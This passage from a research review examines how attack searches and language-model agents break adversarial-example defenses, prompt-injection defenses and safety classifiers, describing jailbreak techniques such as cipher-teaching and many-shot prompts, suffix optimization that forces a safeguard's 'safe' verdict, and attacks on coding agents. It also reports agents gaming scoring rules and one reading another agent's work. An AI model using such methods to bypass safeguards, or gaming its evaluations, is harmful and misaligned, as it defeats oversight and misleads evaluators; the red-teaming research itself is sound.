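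- **Changes to the network.** The program can delete a layer if the layer's output has the same dimensions as its input. It can also apply BPDA with one of three stand-ins: a function that changes nothing, or one of two small networks trained to imitate the original step.

The program uses the altered network only to create adversarial examples. It then checks them on the original defense. The search runs as follows:

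1. Try every available change to the network with one fast attack, and keep the best version.
2. Draw 100 images and try 64 attacks on them, using the results so far to choose promising settings for the next attack.
3. Keep the best quarter of the attacks, double the number of images and test again, until one attack is left.
4. Set aside the images that this attack breaks, and search for another attack on the rest. Stop after three attacks.

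Each attack had half a second to three seconds per image, depending on the size of the network. An attack that ran over the limit got the worst possible score. A search under these limits took from 40 minutes to about 17 hours per defense on a single graphics card.

### Results on 24 defenses

On ten of the 24 defenses, the search found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of images compared with AutoAttack. On the other fourteen, its attacks were about as strong or slightly stronger, and typically ran twice as fast. (AutoAttack was ahead on three of the fourteen, by at most 0.37 points.)

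The gains depended on the type of defense. On five leading adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, the two programs' figures differed by 0.08 points or less. The search gained most on defenses that added something new to the network, such as a detector, random changes to the image or a layer that hides gradients. Three of the ten large gains came from combinations that Yao and colleagues had assembled from existing networks and defenses, so they are weaker evidence about what builders were proposing at the time.

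In one of those combinations, the program did find the component that matters. The researchers took a network whose accuracy AutoAttack had reduced to 5.15% and added image compression and a layer that distorts the output scores. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 15.27%. The search deleted both additions from the copy it attacked and brought accuracy down to 5.24%, almost undoing the new defense. It kept the deletions because they improved the attack, without using any theory of what either layer did.

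The best example of a discovered attack targets a defense that rejects inputs when the classifier isn't confident enough. AutoAttack left this defense with 77.64% robust accuracy. The search combined two versions of Square Attack with Auto-PGD, and gave Auto-PGD a loss that widens the gap in probability between a wrong class and the right one. An image altered this way tends to produce a confident mistake, which gets past the detector. The defense's builders had used a similar objective in their own adaptive attack, but Yao and colleagues had not explicitly listed it among the search's options. The three attacks together reduced robust accuracy to 39.54%, and a longer sequence of eight reduced it to 26.87%.

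Yao and colleagues compared the search with experts on three defenses. In each case, the successful hand-made attack was not among the components.

| Defense | AutoAttack | Attack search | Hand-made attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector that rejects low-confidence answers | 77.64% | 26.87% | 31.6% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Detector based on noise and on the number of steps to an adversarial example | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |

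Tramèr and colleagues beat the defense in the last row with a binary search between two images. The components on the list can't be combined to make that attack. The program instead chose PGD with a simple loss, which worked because it was too weak to produce the excessive confidence that the detector would have flagged. So the search can sometimes succeed without an expert's invention, at least when a cruder attack works nearly as well.

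Hindsight seriously limits the comparison. Yao and colleagues drew their components from attacks that experts had published, and experts had already broken several of the defenses in the test. The results show that a program can select and combine the right components when they are on the list, but not how often the list would contain what is needed for a defense that nobody has broken yet.

### Time limits

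How the program chose the next attack mattered surprisingly little. Picking attacks at random was only 1.3% worse on average. When Yao and colleagues quadrupled the number of combinations by adding useless attacks and losses, 50% more trials were enough to compensate. A long list of attacks is therefore practical if each one takes little compute.

The search can miss attacks that need a lot of computation if its time limit is too short. On an adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All network, with pixel changes capped at 4/255, AutoAttack left 64.91% robust accuracy. The search left 63.56% with a limit of one second per image, and 17.70% with a limit of 30 seconds. The attack it found with the longer limit was NES, which estimates a slope from the network's scores on hundreds or thousands of noisy copies of the image, much as the experts had averaged gradients over 20,000 copies.

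NES had been on the list from the start, but it was too slow to finish within the usual time limit. Yao and colleagues had to raise the limit thirtyfold before the search could establish that such a large computation was worthwhile. The longer search took nearly 26 hours, and running the attack on the test images took another 38.

### Defenses that adapt at test time

Defenses that run an optimization on every input were a harder test of standard tools. Some alter the image to remove adversarial changes, and others adjust the network. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) built attacks by hand for nine of these defenses in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. All nine were less robust than reported, and four lost more than half of their reported robustness. None of the defenses improved on an underlying network that was already robust.

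Several of the builders had used AutoAttack. The table compares three of their figures with what the hand-made attacks found:

| What the defense does | AutoAttack, as reported | Hand-made attack | Network without the defense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moves the network's internal features toward a stable state | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Adjusts the image until the network treats altered copies of it alike | 67.79% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
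| Moves the image toward what a second network judges unaltered | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |

Part of the gap came from how the builders had used AutoAttack. All three groups had relied at least partly on attacking a different network, usually the one without the defense, and feeding the resulting images to the full defense. But when AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the original. The underlying networks in the first two rows were already robust, so most of the images it returned were unaltered. In the second row, this made AutoAttack look weaker than 50 steps of plain PGD, which had left accuracy at 64.64%. Croce and colleagues replaced the unaltered images with the most damaging failed attempt for each, and accuracy was 63.9%. They then attacked the full defense, using BPDA and averaging 16 gradients per step, and reduced accuracy to 58.4%.

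For the defense in the last row, AutoAttack already contained what was needed, and the experts only had to notice that the builders had attacked the wrong function. The defense makes one change to the image, and gradients can pass through that change. Croce and colleagues let them through, ran Auto-PGD on the whole defense with AutoAttack's two types of loss, and brought the figure down to 12.6%.

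Another defense, which purifies an image in several steps, needed a new variation on BPDA. Ordinary BPDA uses only the gradient at the final image. Croce and colleagues instead averaged the gradients over all the intermediate images, so that the attack pushed each of them toward misclassification. Robust accuracy fell to 3.7%, from the 51.02% that the defense's builders had claimed.

Reasoning alone was enough to dismiss one defense, which increases the classifier's confidence in whatever answer it has already given. Since this can't correct a wrong answer, any gain in measured robustness had to come from obstructing the attack. The inflated confidence interferes even with Square Attack, which relies on the network's scores. Under an attack that uses only the final label, accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defense, compared with the 79.2% its builders claimed.

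### What a list of components cannot express

Croce and colleagues concluded that the best attack differed from one defense to the next, but that its main elements came from earlier work, which is the situation an attack search is meant for. Five of their nine attacks used only Auto-PGD, BPDA and gradient averaging, all of which are on Yao's list. However, they didn't report trying a search, and a search might well have run out of time. One of the five defenses takes 407 times as long to classify an image as its underlying network. Another required averaging 200 gradients per step, and Yao's program allows Auto-PGD at most 40.

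More computing power would remove those obstacles. It would not help with an attack that the list cannot describe, such as averaging gradients over the intermediate images of a purification process. The list includes BPDA, but only with its three stand-ins.

Yao's search has a deeper limitation against detectors, because none of its attacks takes the detector into account while altering an image. The program runs many attacks and keeps those that happen to get past the detector. An expert can study how the detector decides and write a loss that targets it, as Tramèr and colleagues did for the defense with one detector per class. Yao's five losses use only the classifier's outputs, so the search could not have broken that defense except by luck.

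The program also depends on someone dividing the defense into parts. It can delete a layer that appears as a separate operation with matching dimensions, as the compression step and the distorting layer did, but it can't detect that operations scattered through the code cancel each other out or that an evaluation script is attacking the wrong network. For the same reason, a list does little to help diagnose faulty code.

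A programmer can close each of these gaps once someone has found it. Adding gradient averaging over intermediate images, for example, could take an afternoon, and the search would then try it on every later defense of that type. This would save experts a great deal of work, but they would still have to invent each technique once. Yao and colleagues accepted this limit, writing that finding truly new attacks was "currently out of reach for fully automated techniques".

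## Can language-model agents break a defense they have not seen before?

An attack search is limited to components that people wrote in advance, and it can remove only those parts of a defense that are already separate in the code. A language model can read a defense's code and write new attack code, so in principle it has neither limit. In 2023, Carlini had a language model write attack code but supplied the ideas himself.

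### GPT-4 and AI-Guardian

In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write the code to break AI-Guardian, a defense that a leading security conference had accepted that year. He described each step in ordinary English and corrected simple bugs by hand.

AI-Guardian relies on secrets. Its classifier $f$ is public, but the defender hides a pattern $Z$, a mask $M$ that decides which pixels the pattern covers, and a permutation $P$ that shuffles the class labels. Training teaches $f$ to label a plain image correctly and to give the shuffled label when the pattern is present. To classify an image, the server applies the pattern, runs $f$ and undoes the shuffle:

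$$g(x) = P^{-1}\big(f(M \cdot x + (1-M) \cdot Z)\big)$$

The builders expected that an attacker who knew only $f$ would produce images that fooled $f$ and not $g$.

Carlini planned to recover the secrets by querying the defended model. He sent it a black image, then a series of images with one lit pixel each. If lighting a pixel left the scores unchanged, the pattern covered that pixel. To find the permutation, he briefly tried to turn each class into every other class on the public classifier and noted which switch was easiest, because training had built that switch into the classifier. To find the pattern, he adjusted a guess by gradient descent until the public classifier, with the guess applied, gave the same scores as the defended model. Each stage recovered its secret perfectly on 100 models he had trained as a test. Once he knew the secrets, an attack on the builders' own models cut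 robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%.

Carlini came up with all the ideas, including the bad ones. In the conversation, which he published in full, he at one point asks for code to recover the pattern before realizing that he needs the permutation first. GPT-4 wrote code that ran correctly, but that attempt failed. GPT-4 did not object to poor ideas or ask about unclear instructions. It rarely made mistakes in routine code, but it did in the complicated algorithmic parts, and Carlini found it hard to explain ideas that the literature seldom discusses. He had no doubt that he could have written the attack faster himself.

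AI-Guardian was also an easy target. Its builders reported that attacks succeeded less than 15% of the time even when the attacker could replace the central 90% of the image. That result immediately made Carlini suspect the tests. He wrote that breaking the defense "did not require new ideas", so a model that could choose among known ideas might have broken it without his help.

### The benchmark

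AutoAdvExBench tests whether an agent can carry out an entire attack on a defense. Carlini and colleagues assembled 75 defenses of image classifiers. Fifty-one are research implementations from 46 papers, limited to code that the team could get to run. The other 24 come from a self-study course that Google published in 2020. They are also defenses from the literature, but they were rewritten to be as simple and easy to analyze as possible. Carlini and colleagues compare these 24 to capture-the-flag challenges, the puzzles that security professionals train on.

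The agent may receive the paper that describes the defense, the defense's source code, a working implementation that classifies images, the limit on pixel changes and 1,000 images. It has to return altered versions of those images within the limit, using any method and unlimited computing time. In early trials, giving the agent the paper did not help and sometimes made it do worse.

A defense counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. This rule is lenient in one way, since an attack can pass while leaving 40% accuracy on a defense that an expert would have reduced to zero. But no attack can pass if a network resists every permitted change on more than half of the images it normally gets right. This is probably true of several adversarially trained networks in the benchmark. The best attacks by any agent left three of them (TRADES,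 AWP and MART) with 57% to 62% accuracy, when breaking them required getting below about 43%. So even a perfect attacker would probably score below 100%, though nobody knows how far below.

### An agent in four steps

When Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1 the paper and code for a defense and asked for an attack, the models broke none of the defenses, even with eight attempts each. When the models could see the errors and revise their code up to 30 times, they broke three defenses between them. Agents designed for general programming tasks did not do significantly better.

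The team then built an agent that works through the attack in the order a person would:

1. Get the defense to run as a function that takes an image and returns a probability for each class. This is the forward pass.
2. Make that function differentiable, so that software can compute gradients through it.
3. Run a one-step gradient attack, to check that the gradient points somewhere useful.
4. Extend it to a full attack of many steps, such as PGD.

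At each step, the agent can read and write files, run code, and check whether it has finished. The sequence of steps includes some human expertise. People had already decided to use a gradient attack and to test the gradient with a one-step attack, so the agent did not have to work out either choice.

The March 2025 version of the paper reports how many of the 51 research implementations each model got through each step:

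| Model | Forward pass | Gradients | One-step attack | Full attack | Average accuracy left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 72.7% |
| o1 | 18 | 14 | 9 | 3 | 76.6% |
| o3-mini | 14 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 78.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 67.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 22 | 13 | 11 | 63.5% |

An attack that returns the images unchanged leaves 85.8%. The counts for the middle steps involve some judgment, because there is no exact test for whether a gradient is useful.

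The later figures, which Carlini and colleagues published at the ICML machine-learning conference in July 2025, are higher. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research implementations and 79% of the exercises, up from 13% and 75% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nearly all of this improvement was on the research implementations. The best ensemble of agents broke 37% and 87%.

An ensemble is a reasonable way to measure an attacker, who needs only one attack to work. In the March results, the models together broke 14 research implementations, three more than the best model alone, because they succeeded on different defenses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning broke three of the 14 that none of the others did, although it did worse overall than the same model without extended reasoning.

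### Where the attacks failed

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of the 51 research implementations, and on 20 of those it never produced a usable forward pass. Most often the defense altered the image in ordinary Python code, which the agent could not convert into the array operations that gradient software needs. With some randomized defenses, the agent had a correct version but failed to identify it as correct because the outputs never matched exactly.

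On nine more defenses, the agent could run the defense but not compute gradients through it, nearly always because the defense contained a step with no straightforward differentiable version. On another nine, it had gradients, but they were useless for finding adversarial examples. In one of these, the agent had wrapped the whole troublesome operation in a block of code with a made-up gradient that just returned the sum of the input pixels. On the last two, the one-step attack worked but the full attack did not.

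Old software caused many of the failures. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in TensorFlow 1, a long-obsolete version of Google's machine-learning library. The agents kept calling functions that don't exist in that version and spent most of their time on the resulting errors. These failures are therefore almost no evidence of whether the agents could have worked out what was wrong with the defenses. Outdated libraries hold up human experts too, and were among the main reasons Carlini and colleagues could not get most of the candidate defenses to run.

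### Engineering or insight?

Twenty-nine of the 40 failures happened before the agent had any gradient to work with, which suggests that these models mostly lacked engineering skill. I would not attribute all 29 to that, though.

Nine of them involved a step without a usable derivative, and experts applying BPDA choose a stand-in for such a step. That leaves 20 failures that were plainly engineering problems and 20 in which an expert's judgment might have made the difference. Some of the second 20 may have involved networks too robust for anyone to break.

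The exercises come close to a controlled comparison because they present real defenses without the engineering difficulties. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises, so it could often find a working attack when the code was clean. The comparison is imperfect because teachers choose defenses with instructive flaws that students are supposed to be able to find. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke only 13 exercises but nearly twice as many research implementations as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If clean code had simply removed one of two obstacles, the model that was better on messy code should have done at least as well on the exercises. With only 24 exercises, part of that gap could be chance.

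For defenses that experts had already broken, Carlini and colleagues also put the published attack paper into the model's context, but the success rate did not significantly improve. An attack paper explains the expert's insight, so it should have helped a good deal if insight had been the main thing missing. The models evidently could not turn the explanation into a working attack on the code they were given.

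The agent was still weak at diagnosis. Carlini and colleagues report that when a defense had masked gradients, the agent never correctly identified a fix. The fixes had been in the literature since 2018, so the agent only needed to recognize which known problem it was looking at, the skill that Carlini attributes to practice.

The results for individual defenses are mixed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All from 85% to 2%, and three other models cut it to 10% or below. That defense masks its gradients, but an automated attack can lower its accuracy without repairing them, as Square Attack did. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-free attacks can break many of the defenses in their benchmark. A low accuracy therefore doesn't show that the agent understood why ordinary PGD had failed.

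Other defenses that experts had beaten held up much better against the agents. The defense based on error-correcting codes, which Tramèr's team had brought below 5% accuracy, kept 63% under the best agent's attack. "Ensemble everything everywhere", which Zhang and colleagues had reduced to 11%, kept 84%. To break these two defenses, the experts had to deal with gradients that were available but misleading.

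Sabre is a useful case because Carlini broke each version with a one-line edit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced the accuracy of the benchmark's first version of Sabre from 99.8% to 3.1% and that of the third from 87.9% to 18.6%. No model broke the second, whose accuracy stayed above 99%. If the benchmark's numbering matches Carlini's, the agent succeeded on the two versions he broke by bypassing an operation and failed on the one that required him to notice that a gradient pointed the wrong way.

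More reasoning did not lead to more successful attacks. OpenAI's o1 got working gradients for 14 research implementations, two more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but completed half as many attacks. When Carlini and colleagues had o3-mini review Claude 3.5 Sonnet's work and offer advice after every five actions, the success rate fell. They suspect that reasoning models need a differently designed agent, so these results may not reflect how well the models understand the defenses.

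The 2025 results are weak evidence that an agent needs a person's insight, because half of the best model's failures in the March results came before it had a running defense to analyze. The results are better evidence that the models of that time could not reliably diagnose a misleading gradient, because in those cases the code was running and the remedy was public.

### Had the models seen the attacks before?

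Experts had already published breaks of several of the benchmark's defenses, including Sabre and k-Winners-Take-All, and the self-study course had been public for about five years. A language model's training data covers much of the internet, so it may include those papers, the attack code or the course. Some of the agents' successes could therefore come from memory, in which case the scores would overstate how well the agents would do against a new defense.

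Carlini and colleagues doubted that exposure to published attacks during training mattered much. They noted that success rates were low and that models did not benefit even from being given the attack paper. The second reason is a good one for the models they tested, because a model that can't use an attack it has been given is unlikely to gain much from partly remembering it. The defense based on error-correcting codes fits this view, since the agents made little progress against it even though its break had been public since 2020.

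Neither reason will hold for stronger models. Success rates have already risen, and a model good enough to implement an attack from a paper could also benefit from remembering one. Remembering old attacks is fair in itself. Experts do it constantly, and an agent that recognizes a familiar flaw in an unfamiliar defense is doing what Carlini says he does. The test is unfair only if the agent remembers how to break the defense being tested. Carlini and colleagues suggest updating the benchmark with new defenses as researchers publish them. A defense that appeared after a model's training ended would be a fair test.

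A second reason for caution about the successes is that the team sometimes used simplified versions of defenses, or settings that were not the best available. They warn against treating any one result as a definitive break of the original defense.

### Coding assistants and prompt injection

Attacking a language model with text takes less engineering because the attacker doesn't have to make anything differentiable. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes using coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code to attack three recent defenses against prompt injection: DataSentinel, MELON and DRIFT. The assistants read each defense's code, found its hidden prompts and the assumptions it relied on, and wrote injections tailored to them. This raised attack success rates by up to 50 to 60 percentage points.

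Here an agent adapted to a defense by reading how it worked, which neither AutoAttack nor Yao's search can do. The defenses were new enough that the assistants are less likely to have memorized published breaks. But the figure is a best case, and a large increase doesn't necessarily mean a defense collapsed. Finding a hidden prompt in source code is also easier than working out why a gradient is misleading. The prompt is still defense-specific knowledge, though, and an attacker may exploit it under the usual threat model, which assumes the attacker knows the design.

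*AutoDojo* (2026) provides newer evidence that automated attacks can adapt to this kind of defense. It tests language-model agents that use tools and read untrusted data. Five defenses had kept the success rate of a fixed set of hand-written injections near zero, but automated adaptive attacks succeeded against all of them except Progent. More generally, the defenses that offered some protection tended to rely on the design of the whole system. The agent in this comparison ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the results might differ with a stronger model.

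### Models from 2026

AutoAdvExBench's published scores come from models much weaker than today's. The newest model in its ICML results is Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. The team's public collection of attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes nothing newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. There appear to be no published results on the benchmark for any 2026 model.

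Results from ordinary software security suggest that agents may have become much better at attacks. *ExploitGym* (2026) measures whether agents can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. With standard protections switched off and a two-hour limit, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. Switching the protections on reduced success substantially but did not eliminate it. The research group Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos Preview was a big jump in the ability to exploit weaknesses in code.

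That work requires an agent to get unfamiliar software running and revise an attack until it succeeds, which is where the 2025 agents most often failed. A 2026 model would very likely get a gradient from many more of the 51 research implementations. It is harder to say how well it would handle a misleading gradient. Carlini and colleagues point out that the internet probably has thousands of tutorials on memory-corruption exploits and far less teaching material on adversarial examples, so skill at writing exploits may not carry over fully to adversarial examples.

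## Do attack-writing agents find new ideas or recombine old ones?

In AutoAdvExBench, agents spent so much effort getting old research code to run that the quality of their ideas is hard to judge. *Claudini* doesn't have this problem, because Alexander Panfilov, Peter Romov and colleagues gave agents working code for 33 published attacks on language models and a script that scored any new attack. The researchers also kept every version the agents wrote, so readers can trace where each improvement came from.

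### The task and the loop

All 33 attacks search for a suffix, a short string of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) that makes the model produce an output the attacker has chosen. If $x$ is the suffix and $t_1, \dots, t_T$ are the tokens of that output, the attacks try to minimize

$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p\big(t_i \mid \text{input containing } x,\; t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}\big)$$

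The loss is close to zero when the model is almost certain to produce the chosen output. Many of the attacks descend from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), published in 2023. GCG uses the model's gradient to shortlist replacement tokens for each position in the suffix, tries a batch of them, and keeps the replacement that lowers the loss most. Like PGD, it needs access to the model's internals.

In most of the experiments the agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code. It repeated four steps:

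1. Read the existing attacks and their scores.
2. Write a new optimizer, meaning a new program that searches for suffixes.
3. Run the optimizer with a fixed amount of computation.
4. Use the result to decide what to try next.

Each new optimizer joined the library, so the agent could build on it later.

### Results on two defended models

The researchers first had the agent attack GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that judges whether a message is safe under a given policy. The agent developed its optimizers on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. I-GCG, the best earlier method, got 47.5% of those requests past the safeguard, while optimizers from two independent runs of the agent got 75% and 80% past it. Both scores come from the versions that did best on those same 40 requests, so luck may explain part of the lead. It probably doesn't explain most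 of the lead, because the loss on those requests also fell, from 0.91 with I-GCG to 0.23.

In another experiment, the agent developed optimizers to make three small models output ten random tokens. Random tokens have no meaning for an optimizer to exploit, so a low loss had to come from better searching. The researchers then used these optimizers on Meta-SecAlign-70B, an unrelated model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. The best ones succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after tuning.

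These figures come from the latest version of *Claudini*. An earlier version reported 40% for the agent against at most 10% for older methods on the safeguard model, and 100% against 56% on Meta-SecAlign. The older methods do much better in the latest version, so the agent's lead on Meta-SecAlign falls from 44 points to 18.

The agent's optimizers also didn't beat earlier methods on every model. The researchers tested both on five small models, using new random targets. The agent's best optimizers had the lowest average loss, but on two models an earlier method beat all of them. On Llama-2-7B, which the agent had practiced on, plain GCG with tuned settings did best.

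### Where the improvements came from

The table shows the agent's progress on one of the practice models, Qwen-2.5-7B. For comparison, the top row gives the best result from Optuna, a standard program for tuning settings, which had 100 trials on each of 25 earlier methods.

| Optimizer | What it does | Best loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I-GCG, tuned by Optuna | Published method | 1.41 |
| Version 1 | Merges several published variations on GCG | 5.24 |
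| Version 6 and its variants | Merges two other published techniques, ADC and LSGM | 0.54 |
| Version 26 and its variants | Same merger, with a different way of adding up losses | 0.12 |
| Version 86 and its variants | Adds random changes when the search gets stuck | 0.37 |
| Version 90 and its variants | Returns to the best point so far before making those changes | 0.90 |

The agent's main improvement was to merge two methods, ADC and LSGM. ADC treats each position in the suffix as a weighted mixture of all possible tokens, adjusts the weights by gradient descent, and gradually forces each mixture toward a single token. LSGM weakens part of the gradient inside the network so that the rest counts for more. Version 26 also summed the losses of several parallel searches instead of averaging them as ADC does, but that is equivalent to changing the learning rate. The rest of the gain came from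 tuning, including 46 variants of version 26 that differed only in their settings. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model the researchers tested separately, also merged the two methods.

The new ideas were mostly ways of escaping a local optimum, a suffix that small changes can't improve even though better suffixes exist elsewhere. They didn't help in this run, as the last two rows of the table show. However, the two best optimizers for the safeguard model each contained something new. One replaced two tokens at a time for most of the search, then one at a time. The other repeatedly scrambled a few tokens of its best suffix and searched again from there. This general technique is at least twenty years old, but the agent added it to this kind of attack on its own initiative. It is unclear how much either change contributed, because both optimizers also merged published methods and changed many settings.

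The agent depended heavily on the library. Claude Opus 4.6's best loss on Qwen was 0.12 when it started from all 33 methods and 2.12 when it started from only GCG. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the loss rose from 1.06 to 6.03. Claude also found another published method online, so even the 2.12 wasn't its work alone. Still, 2.12 beats the 3.78 scored by the best published method with its original settings.

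The agent mostly recombined old ideas, and this worked far better than tuning them one at a time with Optuna, which couldn't merge methods. But this doesn't show that the job needed a language model. An attack search like that of Yao and colleagues might also have tried ADC with LSGM if it had been given the parts of all 33 methods. Someone would first have had to divide the methods into compatible parts, which the agent did itself.

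Originality is also rare when agents do other kinds of research. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, gave seven leading models 36 tasks in AI engineering and research. Language-model judges counted only three of the 252 best solutions as new approaches. It is hard to know how low that is without a count for people given the same tasks and the same few hours.

### Gaming the score

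In one safeguard run, the agent ran out of real improvements at about version 95 and started to exploit the scoring. It made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, tried many random starting points and kept the lucky ones, and began each search from the previous version's suffix. Nearly half of the run's 189 versions came from this phase. The loss on the practice request fell from about 1.2 to 0.03, but the tricks didn't work on the held-out requests.

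GPT-5.5 found a subtler shortcut. In the random-token task, the suffix was longer than the output it had to produce, so the agent could put the desired output into the suffix at the start. This was within the rules, and held-out targets didn't expose it, since GPT-5.5's loss of 0.04 on them was the lowest of any agent's. The weakness appeared only when the researchers tried the optimizer on Meta-SecAlign, where it did worse than the tuned earlier methods. They told the agent not to use the trick again. In a separate run, GPT-5.5 noticed a Claude agent working on the same machines, read its solutions and tried to build on them, so the researchers had to stop and rewind the run.

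Fake improvements are a manageable problem when such an agent tests a defense, as long as the final attack has to work on fresh inputs against the real defense. They then waste computing time but don't produce a false break. A weak defense could still appear robust if the agent uses up its budget on tricks instead of finding a real attack.

### Better optimization or better diagnosis?

*Claudini* presents these results as a lower bound on what research agents can do. Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamentally new algorithms, but they suspect that their setup was part of the reason. Every experiment the agent ran was a complete attack. A human researcher would also test parts of an idea and examine what went wrong inside a failed attack, as Tramèr's team did when they plotted the scores of k-Winners-Take-All.

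A critic can answer that improving an optimizer is different from diagnosing a defense, and that this agent was given a fixed objective and never asked to diagnose anything. For the safeguard model, people had already chosen to force an output that makes the model skip its reasoning and return a verdict of "safe". That choice depends on knowing how the safeguard reaches its decision, much like the objectives that experts wrote for image classifiers. The agent only made it more efficient to search for a suffix that forces this output.

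In the Meta-SecAlign experiment, the agent didn't know what the defense was. The final attack used the defended model's gradients, but nobody had designed the optimizer around how the model resists injections, so it wasn't an adaptive attack in the usual sense. This is some evidence against the claim that breaking a defense always requires an insight into that defense. But tuned versions of older attacks already succeeded 82% of the time, so Meta-SecAlign was a poor test of whether better optimization can beat a defense that stops existing methods.

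### AutoRISE

*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) gave an agent more freedom by letting it rewrite an entire program for generating jailbreaks. The target models could be queried but not inspected. The program started with nine known techniques and used a separate language model to write the prompts. In each cycle, the agent studied which prompts had worked, wrote a hypothesis about why, edited the program and ran it for five minutes. Three language models from different companies judged the target models' answers. The agent kept an edit only if it raised a score based mainly on the success rate, with smaller rewards for variety.

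To find out whether the extra freedom mattered, Gautam and colleagues ran the agent against GPT-4.1 under three sets of rules, for 30 cycles each:

| What the agent could change | Average success, cycles 18 to 30 | Best cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numerical settings | 46% | 55% |
| Settings and prompt templates | 64% | 83% |
| Anything in the program | 79% | 85% |

The agent did best when it could change anything, although its best cycle was only slightly better than with templates. The main benefit was that it kept succeeding from cycle to cycle. It largely recombined existing techniques. It wrote eight new prompt generators, each of which combined at least two of the original nine techniques.

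The better evidence of originality comes from a run against two harder models, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. The original techniques succeeded against them only 1% to 2% of the time. The agent added two new techniques, which produced 97% of the run's jailbreaks. One teaches the model a simple cipher through examples and then sends the request in that cipher. The other puts many harmless questions and answers before the request.

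Gautam and colleagues call these "structural inventions", but researchers had published close relatives of both in 2024, as bijection learning and many-shot jailbreaking. The agent's starting program already included encoding tricks and misleading examples. Its instructions suggested encoding requests as puzzles. The agent may have remembered the published attacks or worked them out again from these hints; the results don't show which. Either way, it recognized that its usual methods had stopped working and found a type of attack that did better. The 200 prompts distilled from the run succeeded 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 26.8% on o4-mini, compared with 1.4% and 11.0% for the best existing collections.

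A parallel run against easier models produced almost nothing new, and three of the original techniques accounted for 90% of its jailbreaks. Gautam and colleagues conclude that the agent invents only when the techniques it already has stop working. The comparison is imperfect because the run against the harder models lasted 150 cycles and the run against the easier ones only 36. But the explanation would also fit *Claudini*, where merging old methods kept lowering the loss and the agent had little reason to try anything else.

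### Agents that have to explain their attacks

AutoRISE's agent writes down why it expects an attack to work, but any edit that raises the score is kept, whether or not the explanation is right. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built a system that attacks coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex and tests its own explanations. Before designing an attack, it states why the attack should succeed and what result would prove that explanation wrong. Another part of the system then compares the explanation with what the target did, and keeps it only after at least three confirmations. One explanation it kept was that a series of routine edits, each harmless alone, can together remove a security check.

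Mao and colleagues then tried the explanations on new tasks, with one attempt per task. Attacks based on them succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best alternative, an adapted version of AutoRISE. Part of that difference may come from the models, because the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to discover their own attacks but Qwen-3.7-Max to generate the alternatives' attacks.

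Two other results are more convincing. When the researchers removed the component that reviews hypothesis quality, the success rate fell only from 74.0% to 72.5% during discovery, but it fell by 17.8 points on new tasks. A system can therefore find attacks that work without learning much about why they work, and its score during the search won't show how much it has learned. The researchers also patched the conditions that the explanations had given as causes, which cut attack success on one set of tasks by 41 points. Those explanations were diagnoses in the ordinary sense, because a defender could use them to decide what to fix.

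However, these were weaknesses in how coding agents respond to instructions and untrusted text. Explaining why a defense's gradients point the wrong way may be a harder problem, and the study doesn't test it.

### An attack on a signature scheme

The closest test of whether an agent can supply an expert's insight comes from outside machine learning. HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* announced that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on HAWK.

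Experts had already worked out what such an attack would need. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, showed that an attacker who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the scheme could recover the secret key with far less work, halving the scheme's security in bits. They found no symmetry an attacker could use, and wrote that their result left HAWK's security unaffected.

The model found one. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, give the details. HAWK's secret key is a two-by-two matrix $B$ with determinant 1. Each of its entries is a sum of powers of a complex number $\zeta$, with $n$ whole-number coefficients. The public key is $Q = B^*B$, where $B^*$ is the conjugate transpose of $B$, and anyone who finds another matrix that gives the same $Q$ can forge signatures. Let $\tau$ be the operation that replaces $\zeta$ with $-\zeta$ everywhere.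 The attack looks for

$$V = B^{-1}\,\tau(B)$$

and works as follows:

1. Write down a set of linear equations that $V$ must satisfy. Although $V$ depends on the secret key, the attacker can compute the equations from $Q$. Their whole-number solutions form a lattice, a regular grid of points, in $n$ dimensions. A direct attack on the key has to work in $2n$.
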